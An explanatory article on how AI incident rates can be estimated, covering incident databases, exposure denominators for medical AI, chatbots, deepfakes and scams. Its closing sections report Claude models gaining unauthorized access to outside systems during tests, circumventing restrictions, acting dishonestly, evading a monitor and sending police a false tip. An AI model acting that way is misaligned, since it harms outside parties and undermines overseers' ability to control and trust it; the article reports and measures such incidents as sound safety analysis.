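McGregor started the AIID to give the AI industry a collective memory of its failures, as aviation has. That purpose doesn't require a denominator. One well-documented case proves that a kind of harm occurs. One of the entries added last winter, for example, says that Waymo cars reportedly passed stopped school buses at least 19 times, which prompted a federal investigation. Engineers can set about fixing that fault without knowing how many buses the cars did stop for. (Showing that the fixes work is another matter. The AIID's own page on aviation says that deaths have fallen 81-fold since 1970 "when normalized for passenger miles".)

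The entries also set a lower bound on total harm, provided that near misses and false allegations are removed. Counting the people harmed is better for this purpose than counting entries, since the Swedish fraud alone had 5,000 victims.

The records are weaker on causes. Paeth and colleagues note that reports of similar driverless-car accidents often lack the technical details needed to tell them apart. Companies have those details and understand the failures best, but they are also the most reluctant to document failures because, as McGregor explains, a written account of harm can become evidence in a lawsuit.

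### Do shares escape the problem?

Analysts who distrust the totals sometimes use shares instead, such as the percentage of incidents that involve fraud. Shares cancel out anything that affects all entries equally, such as growing press interest in AI as a whole, but differences in use or coverage between companies or types of harm still affect them.

An MIT tracker uses a language model to classify entries in the AI Incident Database (AIID). It shows that fraud's share of entries rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share attributed to systems lacking capability or robustness fell. The tracker's notes describe such patterns as "indicative". The falling share need not mean fewer failures, just as a falling share of drug reports need not mean fewer injuries.

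A category's share of entries also depends on where editors look. Political influence operations made up 25 of the 148 entries from May to July 2026, or 17%. Fourteen of the 25 came from Kosovo, and without them the share would have been 8%.

Selection can distort shares even more. Allmendinger and colleagues combined 9,001 incidents from the AIID, the OECD monitor and a third database, and kept the 1,901 they could match to companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before and after the incident. Misuse by malicious actors fell from 43% of all incidents to 8% of the matched ones, largely because nobody had identified the company behind many scams and fakes. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft account for 76% of the matched incidents. This does not show that they are the most dangerous companies, because they have enormous numbers of users, journalists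 watch them closely, and the sample leaves out private companies. One of those, OpenAI, has more recorded incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet.

The study's main result is much more reliable because it is about the incidents themselves. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies' filings had named the type of risk involved, either before the incident or soon after it, for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. Recorded incidents are the proper denominator for these percentages, so no exposure data is needed. Uneven coverage could still bias the percentages, but to produce the whole gap, journalists would have to be about 80 times less likely to report a societal harm if the company had disclosed that type of risk than if it hadn't. The gap was also nearly as wide among companies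 that had incidents of both kinds.

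## Can exposure be estimated for chatbots, deepfakes and medical AI?

Outside driverless cars, anyone who wants to calculate an incident rate must first decide what counts as one use. For medical AI, Santoro describes three possible units. The finest is a single model output, such as a risk score, whether or not a doctor looks at it. A broader unit is the AI-assisted decision, in which a system makes a recommendation and a clinician responds. The coarsest is the patient encounter, which is any visit or stay during which an AI system is running.

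In an invented hospital, 50 patients come to harm in a year:

| Unit of exposure | Uses in the year | Harmed patients per 1,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| Patient encounter | 10,000 | 5 |
| AI-assisted decision | 25,000 | 2 |
| Model output | 2 million | 0.025 |

The rate per output is also easy to change by accident. If the hospital's software starts refreshing risk scores every 15 minutes instead of every hour, outputs roughly quadruple and the rate falls to about a quarter, even though no patient is safer. Decisions are a better unit because they are where AI can change someone's care. But most electronic health records do not mark which decisions involved AI, so for now hospitals can easily estimate only encounters. Counting encounters gives a stay in which AI played a trivial part the same weight as one in which it was the main basis for the diagnosis.

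Even a perfectly measured rate per decision would not show that AI caused the harm. Suppose doctors mostly consult a tool about patients who are hard to diagnose. Those patients tend to do badly anyway, so the rate could be high even if the tool helps. Santoro notes that establishing the cause takes a controlled comparison with unassisted care. He also wants rates broken down by race, gender, insurance status and type of care. An average of 2 per 1,000 could mean 1 per 1,000 for nine-tenths of patients and 11 per 1,000 for the rest.

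### Turning a worry into a countable question

Mengesha and colleagues describe a method for estimating exposure and harm from public data. The analyst first writes the concern as a question in a fixed form: "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" S is the subject, O the opportunity for harm, R the risk event and T the timeframe. S and O together define the denominator, and R defines the numerator. In their main example, S and O together describe conversations in which US users seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. R is a conversation in which the chatbot encourages those thoughts or fails to discourage them, and T is a calendar year.

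The analyst then estimates total harm and exposure for two periods, using the best of four tiers of evidence. Tier 1 is direct measurement, such as mandatory crash reports. Tier 2 combines partial sources, including exposure proxies, measurable stand-ins for exposure that nobody can observe directly. Tier 3 is a range from experts. In Tier 4, the analyst gives no estimate because the experts cannot agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

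Mengesha and colleagues decline to give an estimate for wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition. Seven US federal agencies made about 60,000 facial recognition searches over roughly five years, and there are a few known wrongful arrests a year. State and local police do most of the searching, but nobody systematically counts their searches.

If the evidence is good enough, the two trends give one of four labels:

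| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Incident rate rising** | Escalating | Concentrating |
| **Incident rate falling** | Mitigating | Receding |

The labels describe only the direction of the rate, so total harm can be large and growing even when the label is "Mitigating". Mengesha and colleagues take that label to suggest that safeguards are working, but the rate would also fall if newer users were at lower risk than the early ones.

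### The chatbot estimate, step by step

No public source counts the conversations in the chatbot example, so the researchers started from a figure for ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that around 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had 850 million weekly users by December 2025, so that would be about 1.3 million people a week.

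Mengesha and colleagues took the roughly 18% of ChatGPT users who are in the United States and scaled up for other chatbots using shares of web traffic. This gave 34 million US weekly users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They then assumed that 0.15% of these users had a relevant conversation each week. The estimate for 2024 is equivalent to:

$$51 \text{ million average weekly users} \times 0.15\% \times 52 \text{ weeks} \approx 4 \text{ million conversations}$$

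For 2025, the average is about 154 million users, which gives 12 million conversations.

The harm estimate for each month is the number of conversations multiplied by the share of undesired responses in OpenAI's tests. The estimate uses a share of about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October to December.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
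| Conversations with a harmful response (total harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harmful share (incident rate) | 60% | 33% | × 0.55 |

The paper prints the last change as "3/1.7 = 0.55", which has the fraction upside down. The result itself is right, apart from rounding.

Exposure rose and the rate fell, so the label is "Mitigating". To allow for error, the researchers assumed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of 2 in either direction and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, then simulated many combinations. Their classifier gives a weight of 58.6% to "Mitigating", 31.6% to "Unclassifiable" and 9.8% to "Escalating".

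Under the paper's formulas, the rate falls in about 82% of the simulations and rises in about 14%. The classifier uses the difference, 68%, as the total weight for all four labels and assigns the remaining 32% to "Unclassifiable", so these weights are not simple probabilities.

### Where the falling rate comes from

The fall from 60% to 33% is not an independent observation. The researchers calculated harm as exposure multiplied by the share of undesired responses, so dividing harm by exposure returns that share:

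$$\frac{\text{harm}}{\text{exposure}} = \frac{\text{exposure} \times \text{undesired share}}{\text{exposure}} = \text{undesired share}$$

The 60% rate for 2024 is an input to the estimate. The 33% rate for 2025 is an average of 60%, 20% and 8%, weighted toward the months with more users. Better user figures would hardly change the 2025 rate. Mengesha and colleagues cite a survey in which the share of US adults using chatbots for health information doubled in a year. If relevant conversations had also doubled instead of tripling, the estimate of total harm for 2025 would fall by about a third, but the rate would stay close to 33%.

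These estimates therefore depend on the undesired share, which comes from test conversations that OpenAI says it selected because they were highly likely to elicit bad responses. The company says the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". The true share in 2024 was probably well below 60%, so 2.4 million and 4 million are probably too high. However, a user may have several such conversations in a week, which would raise the true number.

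The evidence that the rate fell is better than the evidence for its level. OpenAI also estimates that undesired responses about suicide and self-harm have become 65% less frequent in actual use since August 2025, though it does not give the rates before and after. Clinicians who rated answers to difficult conversations found 52% fewer undesired ones from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. Mengesha and colleagues assumed a much larger drop of 87%, from 60% to 8%. Applying the clinicians' figure to every month from August would make the yearly rate fall by about 30% instead of 45%.

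Yearly totals also hide a reversal during 2025. Based on the paper's inputs, harmful conversations rise from about 130,000 in January 2024 to over 600,000 in July 2025, then drop to about 110,000 in October. Total harm is higher in 2025 than in 2024, even though the October figure is lower than the one for January 2024. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier cannot detect a spike and reversal within a period.

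The exposure trend has a similar weakness. OpenAI published the 0.15% figure in October 2025, and the researchers applied it to every chatbot and every week of the two-year period. The tripling of relevant conversations therefore reflects only the estimated growth in users and doesn't show whether people became more likely to talk to chatbots about suicide.

The 0.15% is hard to measure because even a good detector produces many false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose 10 in 10,000 users have such a conversation, and a detector catches 9 of them but also flags one in every 1,000 other users. It will flag about 19 users per 10,000, nearly twice the true number. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its figures considerably, and that future figures may not be comparable with these.

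### What the incident database gives instead

Mengesha and colleagues also had a language model search the AI Incident Database (AIID) for the same kind of harm. It found two matching entries for 2024, with one victim each, and 12 for 2025, with a combined harm count between 10,014 and 110,025. Two composite reports account for almost all of the increase in the harm count. One covers chatbot personas that appear designed to promote harm, and the other covers an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal ideation.

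The number in OpenAI's statement includes people who brought up suicide and got a good answer, so it belongs in the denominator, but it was counted in the numerator. It is therefore not a firm minimum for total harm, which is how Mengesha and colleagues treat database counts. Dividing it by the threefold growth in exposure would make chatbots appear over 1,600 times more dangerous in a year. Counting only individual cases gives two in 2024 and six in 2025, which is also a threefold rise and would leave the rate unchanged. These counts are too small to establish a trend in either direction.

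The method works better when the numerator and denominator come from different sources. For automated vehicles, the researchers took crash reports from federal data, 537 in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, and estimated mileage from industry figures. The rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 crashes per million miles. The calculation did not guarantee this fall, but some of it may come from the June 2025 change that exempted many minor crashes from reporting.

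### GitHub stars as a measure of deepfakes

For deepfakes, there is no equivalent of OpenAI's user figures. Abraham and colleagues used the popularity of deepfake software as their exposure proxy. They counted the stars that people had given to eight deepfake programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Since old tools fall out of use, a star loses half its weight every 24 months:

$$\text{weight of a star} = 0.5^{\,\text{age in months}/24}$$

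A thousand stars from four years ago therefore count as 250. The researchers compared this index with 296 deepfake incidents in the AIID from March 2017 to September 2025, adjusting for how often people searched Google for "deepfake". They found that incidents rose above the expected level in March 2022 and stayed there, on average, for the remaining 43 months.

A GitHub star shows that someone noticed a program, but not that anyone used it to make a fake. One scammer can produce thousands of fakes with a single copy, while people who use a commercial app or a chatbot such as Grok may never visit GitHub. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their results describe reporting relative to the availability of tools, not risk adjusted for exposure. They repeated the analysis with half-lives of 6, 12 and 24 months and found a lasting rise each time, although its start varied from September 2021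 to February 2022. This makes it less likely that the choice of half-life produced the rise, but it can't show that stars track use.

In the most recent data, from February to September 2025, the AIID recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the most in any period studied. Yet the adjusted figure was back near its long-run average because the star index had grown so much. The researchers leave open whether deepfakes had really become less risky or the star index had simply grown faster than the incident count.

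### Why scams and cyberattacks resist the method

Deliberate misuse is harder to measure than accidents because attackers do not report their attempts and victims seldom report those that fail. Mengesha and colleagues tried to classify deepfake investment scams in the United States. The FBI received about 48,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2024 and 73,000 in 2025. The right denominator would be the number of times scammers approached someone, including the approaches people ignored, but nobody has that figure.

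An easy substitute is the number of US adults who use the internet, about 249 million. It has barely changed since 2023, so dividing by it still gives a 1.5-fold rise.

The numerator is also uncertain. Only about 4,400 of the complaints from 2025 mention AI, and older surveys suggest that about 4.8% of fraud victims complain to a government body or consumer organisation. The researchers suspect that scam attempts are growing faster than losses, but they class the question as "Unclassifiable", which seems right.

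Data on cyberattacks have the same gap. In a collection of incidents at large financial firms, 87% of cases in one year and 96% in the next were confirmed data breaches. Firms probably deal with failed attacks themselves, so those cases never reach the collection, and the high percentages don't mean that nearly every attack succeeds.

Unlike miles driven or patients treated, the number of attacks can also rise because attackers adapt to better defenses. If better spam filters make each scam message half as likely to succeed, a scammer can send twice as many. The success rate per message then falls by half, but the number of victims stays the same.

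### Who could supply better data?

Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from the companies that run the systems when a harm is already common, as with sexual deepfakes made without consent, or too private for people to report. A survey also provides a denominator because it includes people who were not harmed.

Companies hold much of the data that public databases lack. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, point out that voluntary databases usually leave out sensitive records such as a model's written reasoning. They want developers and the businesses that use AI agents to keep activity logs and give them to investigators on request. The logs are meant to help find the causes of incidents, but complete logs would also show how often agents did the same task without harm.

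Anthropic, Claude's developer, has published how many records it searched after one set of failures. During cybersecurity tests, a faulty setup left Claude connected to the internet, and Claude gained unauthorized access to real outside systems. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. The four incidents involved seven test runs. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This second search found no further incidents as severe.

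Seven divided by 481 million is about 1.5 per 100 million, but this is not a useful incident rate because the scan was deliberately broad and included many transcripts of tasks that gave Claude no occasion to attack anything. Counting them is like including men in a rate of ovarian cancer. BTW Media similarly objects to using the 141,000 runs as a denominator, because they differed in model, configuration and opportunity. A better denominator would be the number of hacking exercises with an accidental internet connection.

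Anthropic gives some of its figures as rates. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the company's safety documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model circumvented restrictions in under 0.01% of completions (model responses) and was clearly dishonest in under 0.0002%. These are upper limits on what the monitoring found, and a limit of 0.01% still allows up to 100,000 cases in a billion responses. Monitoring can also miss cases: when Anthropic tested some newer monitors on its cybersecurity incidents, they missed the one it considered most worrying because the model's reasoning led them to classify the target as simulated.

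In October 2026, Anthropic reported unintended actions by its models, including a false tip about a killing that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the police. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) reports that the model was asked to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) adds that its instructions prohibited logging in and making purchases, but not submitting forms. Calculating a rate for such incidents would require knowing how many runs brought Claude to a form it could submit, and in how many of those it submitted something false.

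The law does little to fill these gaps. Under the European Union's AI Act, providers and users of "high-risk" systems must report serious incidents to national authorities. Providers of general-purpose models that the Act classes as a systemic risk must report them to the EU's AI Office. In April 2026, Santoro expected the incident-reporting rules to take effect that August. Neither the national authorities nor the AI Office has to combine or publish the reports. The Act also requires providers to monitor their systems after release, which could produce usage data, but it does not prescribe a method of analysis.

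California's SB 53 and, from 2027, New York's RAISE Act are narrower. They cover only a few leading developers and only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a system, and they do not require public disclosure. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction with AI-specific incident reporting as of May 2026. None of the reporting duties they describe requires a figure for how much people use the system.
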